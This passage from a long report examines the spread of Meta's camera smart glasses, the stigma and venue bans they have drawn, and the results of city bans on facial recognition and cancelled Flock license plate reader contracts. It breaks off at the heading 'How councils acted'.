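*Price.* Glass cost five times as much as the first Ray-Ban Meta, which sold for $299, even before adjusting for inflation. The gap is wider for people who would have bought new glasses anyway, since part of the $299 covers what they would have spent on an ordinary pair of Ray-Bans. Newsio's *Ray-Ban maker EssilorLuxottica says Meta smart glasses are boosting growth* (2025) lists the 2025 model at $379 and an Oakley version for athletes at $499.

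The low price has cost the companies money. EssilorLuxottica said that AI glasses, along with American tariffs, had reduced its profit margin in 2025. Meta's hardware division, Reality Labs, lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $443 million, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Much of that loss is unrelated to glasses, because the division also makes virtual reality headsets and develops future products. But a company that can lose so much can afford to sell glasses cheaply until people are used to them, which is one of the ways described earlier of getting past a norm.

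*Brand.* In EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026), the company's two top executives call its brands "a powerful driver of demand". They have a commercial interest in saying so, and the Ray-Ban name didn't make Stories a success. But a famous frame does give people a non-technical reason to wear the glasses. Google sought the same advantage in March 2014, when it announced a partnership with Luxottica, which then owned Ray-Ban and later merged with the lens maker Essilor. Later that year, Luxottica's founder, Leonardo Del Vecchio, told the *Financial Times* that he would be embarrassed to wear Glass.

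Ray-Ban Metas are also more useful than Glass was, partly because they still work as sunglasses when the battery is flat, whereas Glass had no use without power. The first Ray-Ban Metas sold well despite running for only about four hours on a charge, which weakens the theory that Glass failed because of its battery life. According to EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026), the glasses now have a 12-megapixel camera and six microphones, and they can translate conversations, summarise missed messages and log the wearer's food from a photo.

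The same filing describes two frames, introduced in March 2026, that EssilorLuxottica designed for people with prescriptions. They can be fitted with progressive lenses and lenses that darken outdoors, so the wearer never needs to change glasses. Someone who buys them to correct their vision will probably wear them all day, including in places where no one would think of bringing a camera.

Meta's glasses are sold in far more shops than Google ever had for Glass. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica had 19,686 shops at the end of June 2026, including franchises, though only some of them stock AI glasses. Customers can try the glasses on next to ordinary frames, with an optician to fit them, and need not think of themselves as buying a gadget.

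### How many have people bought?

EssilorLuxottica reported that it sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. Press reports in August 2026 described this as sales tripling in a year, which if anything understates the growth, because the earlier figure of 2 million covered the 16 months from October 2023 to February 2025.

The 7 million pairs are still few next to the 240 million iPhones sold in the same year, according to The Week, or about 34 iPhones for each pair of glasses. Even if every pair Meta and EssilorLuxottica had sold by mid-2026 belonged to a different American and was still in use, only about one American in 27 would have one. In the worked example, 40% of people had to wear a conspicuous camera before use grew by itself. Meta's glasses have spread with far fewer wearers than that, as the example would predict for a camera that few people notice.

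Shipments of smart glasses kept growing in 2026, though research firms' estimates differ because they count different products. Sataua (2026), in *Instagram cracks down on growing 'pervert glasses' problem with Meta Ray-Bans*, reports that about 2.25 million smart glasses without displays shipped in the first quarter, up 167% on a year earlier, and that Meta had 69.2% of the market. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of 4.2 million AI glasses for the first half of the year, up 127%, of which Meta shipped 3.4 million.

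EssilorLuxottica's own reports show the same trend until the summer. In its *Q1 2026 Revenue* (2026), the company credited AI glasses with supporting 12.5% growth in North America. Its revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter.

Then growth slowed sharply. In October, EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reported that wearables revenue grew 20% in the third quarter. EconoTimes gives that revenue as €486 million, up from €402 million a year earlier, so wearables brought in about 6.5% of the company's total. They contributed about 1.2 percentage points of the company's 7.2% growth that quarter, down from more than 4 points of its 11.7% growth a year earlier.

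The 20% isn't quite comparable with the previous quarter's near doubling, because wearables also include Nuance Audio, a line of glasses for people with hearing loss. If Nuance Audio had brought in €40 million of last year's €402 million and had since doubled, AI glasses would have grown by only 12%. If its sales had fallen, AI glasses would have grown by more than 20%.

Revenue growth can also understate growth in the number of pairs sold. In June 2026 the two companies introduced Meta-branded frames from $299, 21% less than the $379 Ray-Bans. In the extreme case, if the average price fell by that much, revenue growth of 20% would mean 52% more pairs sold.

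### Did the backlash slow demand?

The timing partly fits the idea that bad publicity hurt sales. Growth slowed between July and September, when Instagram was removing harassing videos and British venues were asking customers to take the glasses off. But *Wired* had reported in March that men were using the glasses to film women secretly, and revenue almost doubled in the following quarter. If bad publicity put buyers off, it did so only after a delay or once there was enough of it.

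The slowdown in sales of Meta's glasses has several other possible causes. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report, confirms the slowdown but doesn't attribute it to privacy. Analysts at Bernstein pointed to Google's plan to launch its own AI glasses by the end of 2026, and some customers may be waiting for them. Others may have been waiting for new models from Meta. ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica s'envole après un 3e trimestre meilleur que prévu* (2026) quotes the broker Stifel, which expected strong launches in the fourth quarter and saw no sign of a slowdown across EssilorLuxottica in early October. Growth rates also nearly always fall as a product's sales increase.

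Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that growth in AI glasses had partly made up for falling headset sales, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Meta降低消费级VR硬件优先级，更多资源转向可穿戴设备与AI* (2026). So demand was still growing, but we don't know how fast it would have grown without the backlash.

Sales by country would be better evidence. If British sales fell after the refusals there while sales in similar countries kept rising, disapproval would be the most likely cause. EssilorLuxottica publishes revenue by region, but it combines camera glasses with its other products. Figures on returns and monthly use would also help, since sales figures include glasses that their owners are too embarrassed to keep wearing.

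Investors have reacted more clearly than shoppers. *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (trend, 2026) reports that the company's market value had nearly halved since its record of €149 billion. According to the article, analysts blamed worries about its management and about smart glasses, especially privacy and uncertain sales. The shares then rose more than 14% in a day when the October results beat expectations. A falling share price can put pressure on a company even if its customers don't care, although nobody can say how much of this fall was due to privacy.

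### "Pervert glasses"

By July 2026, people online were calling the Ray-Ban Metas "pervert glasses". Sataua connects the nickname to prank videos and to clips by pickup artists who secretly film the women they approach in public. The Week quotes a CNN report that these videos attract misogynistic comments and that the men often cover the recording light with tape. Meta has since changed the glasses to make this harder.

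Some objections to the glasses came from people with a public platform. The organiser of several British Comic-Con events banned them after celebrity guests and attendees complained about covert recording. The restaurateur Jeremy King told the *Guardian* that diners shouldn't wear them in his London restaurants. Earlier in the year, a judge had rebuked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for wearing them to a trial about the harms of social media. The writer James Pero called that episode a giant red flag for everybody else. Victoria Song of The Verge judged the revival of smart glasses "fragile" because Meta already had a poor reputation for privacy.

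That reputation matters to owners as well as bystanders. A lawsuit alleges that contractors in Kenya reviewed footage from the glasses that included people undressing and using the bathroom. Anyone put off by this is worried about their own footage, so their reluctance isn't a result of stigma.

The nickname "pervert glasses" also describes the object, unlike "glasshole," which described the wearer. Google could tell its customers not to be glassholes, but "pervert glasses" applies even to a pair whose owner has never filmed a stranger.

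### Does the stigma attach to owning them?

Much of the pressure is still about how people use the glasses. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, promised to remove videos that exploit or harass people, but not everything filmed with the glasses. The pub chain Wetherspoon objects to customers who record staff or other drinkers without consent. On this view, someone who listens to music through the glasses has done nothing wrong.

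Other people object to the glasses themselves. King's rule applies even to diners who don't intend to film, and petitioners in Britain are asking Parliament to ban sales of the glasses. The owners who told Engadget they wear theirs less often because they fear looking creepy hadn't been caught misusing them.

Disapproval of wearers who secretly film strangers can easily spread to those who don't. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 wearers film strangers this way and post the videos, while the rest take calls and photograph their children. Millions of people may see the videos, but hardly anyone notices the other 990 wearers. A woman who sees the glasses in a bar can't tell which kind of wearer she is looking at. If she assumed the worst, she would be wrong about 99% of them, but she loses little by avoiding an innocent man and could lose a lot by trusting the wrong one.

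So the stigma does attach to owning the glasses, at least among people who recognise them and have heard the stories, but it is too weak or too patchy to have stopped millions of people from buying them. It is harder to say how many people feel this way, because a nickname can spread widely online without most of the public having an opinion.

A survey could directly measure the stigma of owning camera glasses separately from disapproval of filming with them. Researchers would show each respondent one of three descriptions of the same man in the same bar, wearing ordinary glasses, wearing camera glasses with the camera off, or filming with them. If people thought less of him with the camera off than in ordinary glasses, the difference would be the stigma of ownership. Any further drop when he filmed would be disapproval of the filming. The Toluna and Pew polls of 2014 couldn't make this distinction,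 because neither described a wearer who wasn't recording.

The stigma of owning smart glasses would most affect people who use the new prescription frames as their only glasses. In a restaurant, for example, they couldn't put them away to reassure people at the next table and still read the menu.

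## Can venues keep camera glasses out?

A courthouse can probably keep camera glasses out, because officers control the entrance and can turn people away. A pub is less likely to succeed, since its staff have to spot the glasses across a busy room and then persuade the customer to take them off. Courts, schools, theatres, nightclubs and conferences brought in rules about the glasses in 2026. In November, *Some Places Have Already Banned AI Glasses* (Parvez, 2026) described the list as still growing.

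Some venues forbid recording without permission, whatever the device, while others forbid camera glasses entirely. Venues often choose the full ban because they can't tell whether a pair is recording.

### New York's courts

New York's courts have prohibited video for nearly 75 years, according to The East Hampton Star (2026). Existing rules against recording cover photographs, film and audio anywhere in a courthouse, including the hallways, even when the court isn't sitting (virtual.reality.news, *New York Smart Glasses Courthouse Ban*). Since 20 July 2026, visitors can't take smart glasses inside.

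Justin Barry's one-page memo to court administrators, *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (2026), banned any eyewear or headwear containing "a camera, microphone, computer or other technology" that lets the user record video or audio. The ban applies regardless of brand and includes glasses that record only sound, but it is limited to devices worn on the face or head. It doesn't cover a Looki L1 clipped to a jacket, although recording with one would still break the older rules.

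*Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) counts 1,240 courts where visitors must hand any smart glasses to uniformed staff, who keep them until the visitor leaves. Anyone who refuses can't come in. The rule applies to litigants, lawyers, witnesses, relatives and the courts' own employees.

The New York State Unified Court System (2026) makes no exception for prescription camera glasses. On a sign for courthouse doors, it asks people who need prescription lenses to bring a regular pair. That is easy for people who know the rule in advance, but a witness who first learns of it from the sign has to testify without her glasses or go home for another pair and risk being late. Unlike a pub customer, she can't go somewhere else. The memo doesn't provide for disabled visitors either, so a blind litigant would have to ask the court separately for an accommodation.

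### Other courts

Some American courts banned smart glasses before New York did, although Andrus (2026), in *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court*, calls New York the first state to impose such a ban. Gizmodo's *I Wouldn’t Plan on Wearing Smart Glasses to Court Anytime Soon* mentions existing bans in Hawaii and Wisconsin, and one that Philadelphia was about to introduce.

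The Philadelphia courts' ban on smart glasses began on 30 March 2026 and includes prescription pairs. According to 6abc's *Philadelphia Courts implement ban on smart/META AI eyeglasses* (2026), people who break it could face criminal contempt charges, arrest and prosecution. The courts wanted to prevent secret recording and the intimidation of witnesses. Somebody could also film jurors and identify them later, though Gizmodo knew of no confirmed case. A court representative said the courts banned the glasses from the building because they are hard to detect in courtrooms. Yet the week before the ban began, the courts had no plans to check people's glasses at the entrance, so a pair could still go undetected.

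Courts in England and Wales followed in August. TechRepublic's *England and Wales Courts Ban Meta Smart Glasses Over Recording Risks* (2026) reports that security staff take Meta glasses at the entrance and return them when the visitor leaves. The law already let court officers search for and remove items that could be weapons or could interfere with order or safety, according to HM Courts & Tribunals Service's *Security in our court and tribunal buildings* (2018). Recording without permission can be contempt of court, for which Legal Cheek's *Courts ban Meta glasses* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both.

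Local Government Lawyer's *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals* points out that the same courts let lawyers and the public bring in smartphones, which also record video and sound. Treating the two devices differently makes more sense if the aim is to stop recording that nobody notices, because people in a courtroom can usually see a phone pointed at a witness. It would be inconsistent if the rules depended on what a device can do.

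Glasses can also undermine a trial without recording anything. Gizmodo reported in March 2026 that a London court had caught a man receiving answers through smart glasses during cross-examination. The judge noticed that he seemed to "pause quite a bit". A ban on recording eyewear might not cover glasses that only show text to the wearer, and officers looking for a camera lens could easily miss them.

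### Pubs, restaurants and nightclubs

*UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (PetaPixel, 2026) lists the pub chain Wetherspoon among the venues and quotes Tim Martin, who leads it, as saying "our instinct is to say turn off the cameras". The company then denied having banned anything. A spokesperson told Carey (2026), in *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports*, that Wetherspoon had no specific policy on smart glasses and applied the same rule against covert recording to them as to phones.

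A man who wears Ray-Ban Metas at the bar only to listen to music hasn't broken Wetherspoon's rule. If he says that is all he's doing, the bartender can look for the recording light, but has no power to search him or confiscate the glasses. A New York court officer has an easier job, because the court's rule applies whether or not the glasses are recording.

The pub has a legal right to exclude him. A landlord in England can generally ask a customer to leave, provided the reason isn't discriminatory, and a customer who stays is trespassing. But a pub needs customers, and its staff may not want to argue with one over a suspicion.

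Restaurants and private clubs are better placed to keep the glasses out. The restaurateur Jeremy King, whose ban came up earlier, told the *Guardian* he wouldn't knowingly allow any invasion of guests' privacy except "with the eyes we were born with". His staff see each guest up close when they greet them and show them to a table. The Next Web reports that Soho House, a private members' club, has extended its filming ban to the glasses and may ask members to remove them. A member who refuses has more to lose than a pub customer, who can go to another pub.

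Basement, a techno club in Queens, New York, has the strictest of these rules. Staff will ask anyone they find with smart glasses to leave, even if the glasses are in a bag, and may ban that person permanently. Hypebot's *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses to Protect Fan Privacy* reports that the club has prohibited photos, video and phones since it opened in 2019. Its regulars therefore already expected each other not to film, and the new rule extended that norm to smart glasses. The Danish venue Radar only asks guests to put the glasses away.

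### Conferences and festivals

In 2026, DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, banned "Meta-style glasses with recording capabilities". It already had an official photo policy, unchanged since 2023, that lets people take pictures but requires the consent of nearly everyone in them except speakers on stage. Slashdot's *DEF CON Bans Meta-Style 'Pervert Glasses'* reports that the organisers made no exception for prescription lenses and told attendees to pack other eyewear if they needed it.

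Burning Man, the week-long gathering in the Nevada desert, still relies on consent. Burning Man Project's *Cameras in BRC* makes asking permission before photographing or recording anyone a condition of entry. The list of prohibited items in the 2026 survival guide (Burning Man Project, 2026) includes animals, fireworks and unregistered drones, but not smart glasses.

Burning Man's organisers give each professional camera a numbered tag so that people can report a photographer who behaves badly. If the camera has no tag, people should find one of the event's rangers. This works reasonably well for cameras that people can see, but someone filmed by a passing stranger's glasses may have nothing to report. The event already makes people register drones in advance and could try the same with camera glasses, though unregistered glasses would be harder for gate staff to find than an unregistered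 drone.

### Cinemas

British cinemas have had a policy against wearable cameras since 2014. On 20 August 2026 the UK Cinema Association, a trade body, announced that many operators were introducing policies "to prohibit and/or restrict" camera glasses because of privacy and film piracy. Piracy Monitor's *UK Cinema Association warns against 'Smart Glasses' piracy and privacy concerns* prints the full statement. *UK cinemas consider ban on Meta glasses* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the association knew of no bans by its members that day.

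But when Google Glass reached Britain, the same body, then called the Cinema Exhibitors' Association, issued a policy asking customers not to bring wearable cameras into auditoriums, even when no film was playing. Cineuropa's *UK cinemas ban Google Glass* quotes its reasons, which included customers' privacy as well as film theft. The Next Web's *Cinemas, schools and ICE are all banning Meta smart glasses* found that the policy was still on the association's website. Cineworld's *Terms, privacy & legal* also forbids recording equipment in the chain's auditoriums and gives "Google Glasses" as an example.

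The old policy seems to have been largely forgotten. Few people bought Glass, so staff had little practice enforcing it. GBH's *Google Glass faces a ban in British movie theaters* (2014) also noted that the association could only make recommendations. A venue ban can stay on a website for years without being enforced.

Staff may not know what to look for either. The anti-piracy guidance that cinemas use advises staff to watch for "a small green or red glow" in the dark, but the recording light on Ray-Ban Metas is white.

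### Schools and workplaces

School districts in Florida, California and Nevada have explicitly banned the glasses. Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism reviewed large numbers of videos that pupils had filmed with smart glasses inside American middle and high schools and posted online, according to The Next Web. Teenage boys filmed all the videos she found, mostly of girls. Some boys mocked the girls' appearance or followed them after they walked away.

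In one video, a pupil drops his phone into a pouch of the kind schools use to enforce phone bans. He filmed it with the glasses he was wearing, a substitute camera that the school had missed. South Korea keeps the glasses out of exam halls for a different reason, to prevent cheating.

Schools see the same pupils every day, so a teacher who spots the glasses once can watch for them afterwards. Employers have the same advantage with their staff. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told its staff in August not to wear Meta glasses at work because they could capture sensitive information. A spokesperson said the agency had always prohibited personally owned body-worn cameras.

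### What makes a ban enforceable

A ban on camera glasses is easiest to enforce if the venue has a controlled entrance, staff who can recognise the glasses, a penalty that wearers care about and a legal right to exclude them, but few venues have all four.

| Venue | Check on arrival | What staff can do | What a wearer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts in England and Wales | Security search | Hold the glasses until the visitor leaves | Up to two years in prison for recording |
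| New York courts | Officers at the entrance | Refuse entry to anyone who won't hand the glasses over | Being turned away; the memo sets no separate penalty |
| Philadelphia courts | No check for glasses planned before the ban began | Enforce a ban on the whole building | Contempt charge, arrest and prosecution |
| Basement nightclub | Door staff | Make the wearer leave, even with the glasses in a bag | A permanent ban from the club |
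| Wetherspoon pubs | Usually none | Ask the customer to turn the camera off or leave | Having to find another pub |

A severe penalty can partly make up for weak detection. A lawyer who might lose a career over a contempt charge would probably leave the glasses at home even if they were unlikely to be caught. But a prankster on his first visit to a pub loses almost nothing if staff throw him out, and he may even gain a video.

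Recognition is harder to fix, because staff can miss camera glasses or wrongly suspect ordinary ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 people wearing glasses enter a concert hall and ten of them have camera glasses. Door staff spot half of those ten and wrongly suspect 2% of the other 390. They would challenge five people correctly and about eight by mistake, and five pairs of camera glasses would still get in. Staff who are embarrassed by their mistakes may stop challenging people.

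As camera glasses spread, a ban gets more accurate but harder to enforce. If 100 of the 400 wore them, the same staff would make 50 correct challenges a night and only six mistaken ones. But they would have to confront those 50 customers, some of whom couldn't see the stage without their glasses. At some point the venue may prefer to drop the ban.

Courts can reduce both kinds of mistake by examining the glasses by hand, which works best for models with a visible lens. Gizmodo points out that a wearer can hide the lens with a sticker and still use the sound or the display. Bans that name Meta may also confuse staff when they see another brand, such as the Xiaomi, RayNeo and Rokid camera glasses that virtual.reality.news mentions.

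The evidence of evasion comes from the London witness, who gave himself away by pausing too long, and the schoolboys, who posted their own videos. Neither case shows how many people follow the rules, and the witness wore his glasses before the courts of England and Wales announced their ban. To measure compliance in New York, the courts could publish how many pairs officers hold each month and how many they later find inside court. Covert test visits would also reveal glasses that officers miss.

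### Prescription lenses and disabled users

People who need glasses to see can't always comply by taking them off. ATG Theatres will ask audience members to remove camera glasses during a show, which would leave a short-sighted wearer unable to see the stage clearly. The usual reply is that they can carry a spare pair. That is a modest burden for someone who plans ahead and has one, but it makes camera glasses much less practical as an only pair, which supporters of the bans may welcome.

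Blind people often wear the glasses for the camera. RNIB, a British charity for people with sight loss, says Ray-Ban Metas can describe surroundings, read out menus and signs, and connect the wearer by video to a sighted volunteer through the Be My Eyes service. A blind diner can also point a phone at a menu, but that takes a hand, which is awkward for someone holding a cane or a guide dog's harness.

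Deaf people may need only a display in their glasses. The Next Web notes that smart glasses can show bespoke subtitles in a cinema. This doesn't require a camera, so a cinema could allow camera-free caption glasses without making it easier to film the screen. New York's broader definition might still bar glasses whose microphone can record sound.

Meta argues that restricting the technology "would be a major step backwards" for disabled people. Critics reply that the company uses disabled people to make a mass-market camera look benign, a charge that appears in a summary of BanRay.eu's *Your face is not inventory*. Even if that is true of Meta's motives, a blind diner may still need the glasses to read a menu. Critics also reply that disabled people are themselves bystanders. Tech Policy Press' *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is an Afterthought* points out that many blind and low-vision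 people can't see the recording light, so they can't tell when a stranger is filming them.

A narrower ban could let disabled visitors apply for an exemption. *Philly courts will ban all smart eyeglasses starting next week* reports that Philadelphia's courts allow exceptions with prior written permission from a judge or court leaders. Courts can manage this because people usually know their hearing date in advance. A pub would have to decide on the spot, and staff might question a blind customer about his disability in front of a queue. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, so a pub that refused every exception could face a legal claim.

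Wetherspoon's rule avoids most of this trouble because it lets the blind customer keep the glasses on. But it protects other customers less, since they have to trust that he isn't recording.

### The comparison with CCTV

BanRay, a European campaign that began in April 2026, wants bars, gyms, offices and schools to set rules for camera glasses. It argues that a venue with a policy for its security cameras should also have one for customers' glasses, according to AI in Arabia's *Your Face Is Not Inventory* (2026). The campaign offers door signs modelled on no-smoking signs. In the United States, Fight for the Future's *Safety Advisory* (2026) urges family-friendly businesses, hospitals and places of worship to put up signs banning the glasses, mainly to protect children.

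The comparison with CCTV is good in some respects. Wetherspoon says that legislation strictly controls the data from its own cameras, but regulating a venue's cameras doesn't cover glasses worn by customers. If a customer films the same room with glasses, the pub may not know that the footage exists, and it can't delete it or find out who has seen it.

The summary of BanRay's site also describes the glasses as recording continuously, which overstates the case, since wearers normally choose when to film.

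A venue could also accept BanRay's argument without banning any device. Phones raise the same problem, and a rule against filming people without permission covers both. A sign saying the room is camera-free may do harm if staff can't enforce it, because customers might speak more freely near a camera they haven't noticed. But a sign also gives staff something to point to, and it may encourage customers who had kept quiet to object.

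### Outside the door

Rules set by pubs and courts don't apply on the street, where many of the harassing videos are filmed. Carey quotes Henry Angus of the company Education Cubed, who argues that regulation is overdue if every venue has to write its own policy. Norway's proposed ban in public places would go further than any venue can.

If enough venues ban camera glasses, fewer people may also wear them on the street. Someone who buys only one pair of prescription glasses has less reason to choose a pair that he must take off at work, in court and at the theatre. The effect would be weakest among people who bought camera glasses to film strangers, because they can carry an ordinary pair to wear the rest of the time.

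Some campaigners have moved from venues to shops. In August 2026 a group called Stop Smart Glasses began a campaign in Ireland and Britain against mass-market sales. The Irish Times' *New campaign aims to ban smart glasses* (2026) reports that the campaign gives supporters a database of places that sell the glasses and template letters to politicians. Its targets include opticians, who can refuse to stock camera glasses without having to recognise them when someone is wearing them. But the glasses also help some of the people opticians serve. Meta's Irish branch has donated 15,000 pairs to the charity Vision Ireland for people who are blind or have low vision.

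## What have city bans and cancelled camera contracts achieved?

City bans on facial recognition have reduced but not ended police use of the software, because officers can ask another agency to run a search for them. Public opposition to license plate readers has had larger effects. Nearly 300 American local governments have cancelled contracts, mostly in 2026, and the biggest supplier, Flock Safety, lost about a third of its staff in autumn 2026. But Flock says it gains customers faster than it loses them, and some cities that dropped it bought similar cameras from a rival.

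People who object to a street camera have to pressure whoever pays for it, usually a council, a sheriff or a police department. All of these need some public goodwill.

### San Francisco and Portland

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The police may not use the software or any information from it. The ban doesn't apply to shops, residents or federal agencies.

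The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban. The department said none had produced a match and the requests had broken the rule, but the city imposed no penalty. In Austin, Texas, which adopted its own ban in 2020, officers had police in a neighbouring city run at least 13 searches for them. These counts include only the searches that reporters could find in records, and officers could keep a request out of the records by making it over the phone.

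San Francisco's ordinance also required departments to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. Voters loosened that rule in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which let the police try new tools for a year before submitting a policy. The city began installing 400 license plate readers from Flock the same year. The ban on facial recognition was still in force in 2025, but by then the police could use the plate readers to look up where a suspect's car had been.

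Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, when it banned facial recognition by city bureaus and, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue the business for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is more. Shoppers would have trouble using this right because they can't tell by looking at a camera whether it recognises faces.

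A large company has more to lose from such a lawsuit than a corner shop. When Amazon launched face recognition for its Ring doorbell cameras in 2025, it left out Portland, as well as Illinois and Texas, which have state laws on biometric data. Portland's rule therefore changed what a national company sold there without anyone having to catch it breaking the rule.

### New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, after years of denials, its police had admitted using it through state and federal partners. Killings rose sharply after the ban. In July 2022 the council let officers request searches again for violent crimes, if a supervisor approved and the department reported each request. Officers still could not use the software to watch people live.

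*Politico*'s 2023 analysis of the reports found that officers had made 19 requests between October 2022 and August 2023. Officers withdrew two, and the department's reviewers refused two. Nine of the remaining 15 searches found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Nearly all the people police searched for were Black.

San Francisco's ban probably prevented most of the searches that its officers would otherwise have made. According to the reports, New Orleans officers made about 21 requests a year when they had permission, while the known total in San Francisco, which has more than twice the population, is about one a year. The comparison is rough because the two cities differ in many ways, and hidden searches would narrow the gap.

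In New Orleans, the larger evasion bypassed the reports. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, had been running live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones for about two years. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. The police superintendent had paused them a month earlier, and the council then considered legalizing live alerts. Project NOLA wasn't a city department, so it could keep its cameras running while the city decided.

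### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's council approved new streetlights in 2016 to save energy and count traffic. About 3,200 of them had cameras, which the police began using for investigations in 2018. Most residents found out the following year. After protests, the mayor ordered the cameras switched off in September 2020 until the city had rules for them.

The council finished those rules in 2022. They are a type of surveillance-oversight ordinance that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began promoting in 2016 and about two dozen places have adopted. Under a typical ordinance, a department that wants a surveillance tool has to publish a policy for its use, defend the policy at a public hearing, win a council vote and report every year on how it used the tool. The ordinance doesn't ban any tools, but it gives opponents a hearing to attend and documents they can challenge.

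Opponents in San Diego used that chance but failed to stop the cameras. The city's new Privacy Advisory Board voted against a police proposal for 500 streetlight cameras with license plate readers, but the council approved them in August 2023. The switch-off had lasted about three years. In early 2024 the council narrowed the ordinance after departments complained that it covered too many ordinary tools, and in December 2025 it voted to keep the plate readers. The city ended up with fewer but more capable cameras than before, and with public reports on how the police use them.

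### Did the bans affect crime?

Nobody seems to have measured how a city's ban affected crime. The closest research covers cities that adopted facial recognition. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that violent crime rates fell after police started using it. In an earlier study, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that facial recognition was associated with wider racial gaps in arrests.

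The later result is only moderate evidence against the bans. Police departments that bought facial recognition early may also have bought other technology or changed how they worked, and statistical controls can't remove all such differences. A large effect on crime is also hard to reconcile with how New Orleans used the software. It ran 21 searches a year, most of them fruitless, and so few could hardly change a city's murder rate. A department that runs thousands of searches a year might get a different result.

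### How Flock's network works

Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, sells license plate readers to police departments, shops and homeowners' associations. A typical camera photographs the back of each passing car. Software reads the plate, identifies the make, model and colour, and stores these with the time and place. If the plate is on a "hot list", such as a list of stolen cars, the system alerts the police at once. Otherwise the record stays in the database for possible later searches.

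Police can search Flock camera records without knowing a car's plate number. According to Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026), they can look for a type of vehicle in a given area, map a car's past journeys and predict its route. They can also run a "convoy analysis", which lists other cars seen near the target, so a driver can come under suspicion for having been near it. Officers don't need a warrant for these searches.

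Flock operates more than 120,000 license plate cameras, according to Wenk's *Flock Safety to lay off 28% of workforce* (2026). The company says they read 20 billion plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026), which is an average of about one reading per camera every 16 seconds.

The most contentious feature is sharing camera access. An agency that joins Flock's national network can search cameras far outside its own area, and other members can search its cameras in return. This makes a contract for eight cameras much more useful to the police than the cameras would be alone. However, a town council can regulate only its own officers, not the thousands elsewhere who may look up its residents. In terms of contextual integrity, a driver in Santa Cruz who would accept the local police as a recipient of the data may not accept a sheriff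 in Texas.

### What set off the revolt

Plate readers spread for about two decades before most people noticed them. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) traces much of the early opposition to President Trump's immigration crackdown. Search logs showed that local officers in several places had given "ICE" or "immigration" as their reason for looking up cars, apparently on behalf of federal agents. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied having federal contracts. In August 2025 the company admitted to a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection, and Langley later acknowledged that some of its public statements had been inaccurate.

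Santa Cruz also had a legal problem. California forbids its cities to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but Flock's system had let outside agencies search Santa Cruz's data without the city's knowledge (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*). In January 2026, the council voted to end the contract, less than two years after it began.

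Sheriff's deputies in Texas used Flock's shared camera network to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The search became the best-known example of what such a network could do, and it alarmed people in states where abortion is legal because their own towns' cameras could help enforce another state's laws.

Reports then emerged of officers using the cameras for personal purposes. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) summarises an August 2026 *Washington Post* investigation that found more than 50 officers whom authorities had accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, some of them to track former partners. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) lists more than 140 examples of misuse involving various brands, including stalking and wrongful stops and detentions.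 The institute has an interest in finding cases because it is suing two cities over warrantless use of plate readers, but police departments don't deny that misuse occurs. Texas prosecutors indicted a Lufkin officer on 100 felony charges.

Neither total shows how common misuse is, because nobody knows how many improper searches went unnoticed. An auditor usually sees only the reason the officer typed in, and an officer who is stalking someone can enter a false one, such as "stolen vehicle". Audits can also flag legitimate searches. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, or 11%, for a closer look. Some of the 85 were for homicide and stolen-car investigations.

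The cameras also make mistakes. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, describes an audit by a Los Angeles inspector general, which found that the city's police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. Such an error can lead armed officers to stop the driver.

Some police chiefs also felt misled. Chief Kenneth Fitzgerald of Bellingham, Massachusetts, had assured residents that the town's Flock cameras only read plates. During an investigation, his department learned that the cameras came with Free Form, an AI tool that searches video using plain-language descriptions. *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Fitzgerald was concerned because his assurance had turned out to be wrong, and that Bellingham was among the communities that dropped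 Flock that August.

Langley's response to critics may have lost Flock some allies. In 2025 he called DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps the cameras, "terroristic", and told customers about a coordinated attack by activists who wanted to normalise lawlessness. Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, wrote back that the people raising concerns in his town were local citizens and that their questions were "democracy in action". Staunton cancelled its contract with Flock days later.

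### How councils acted

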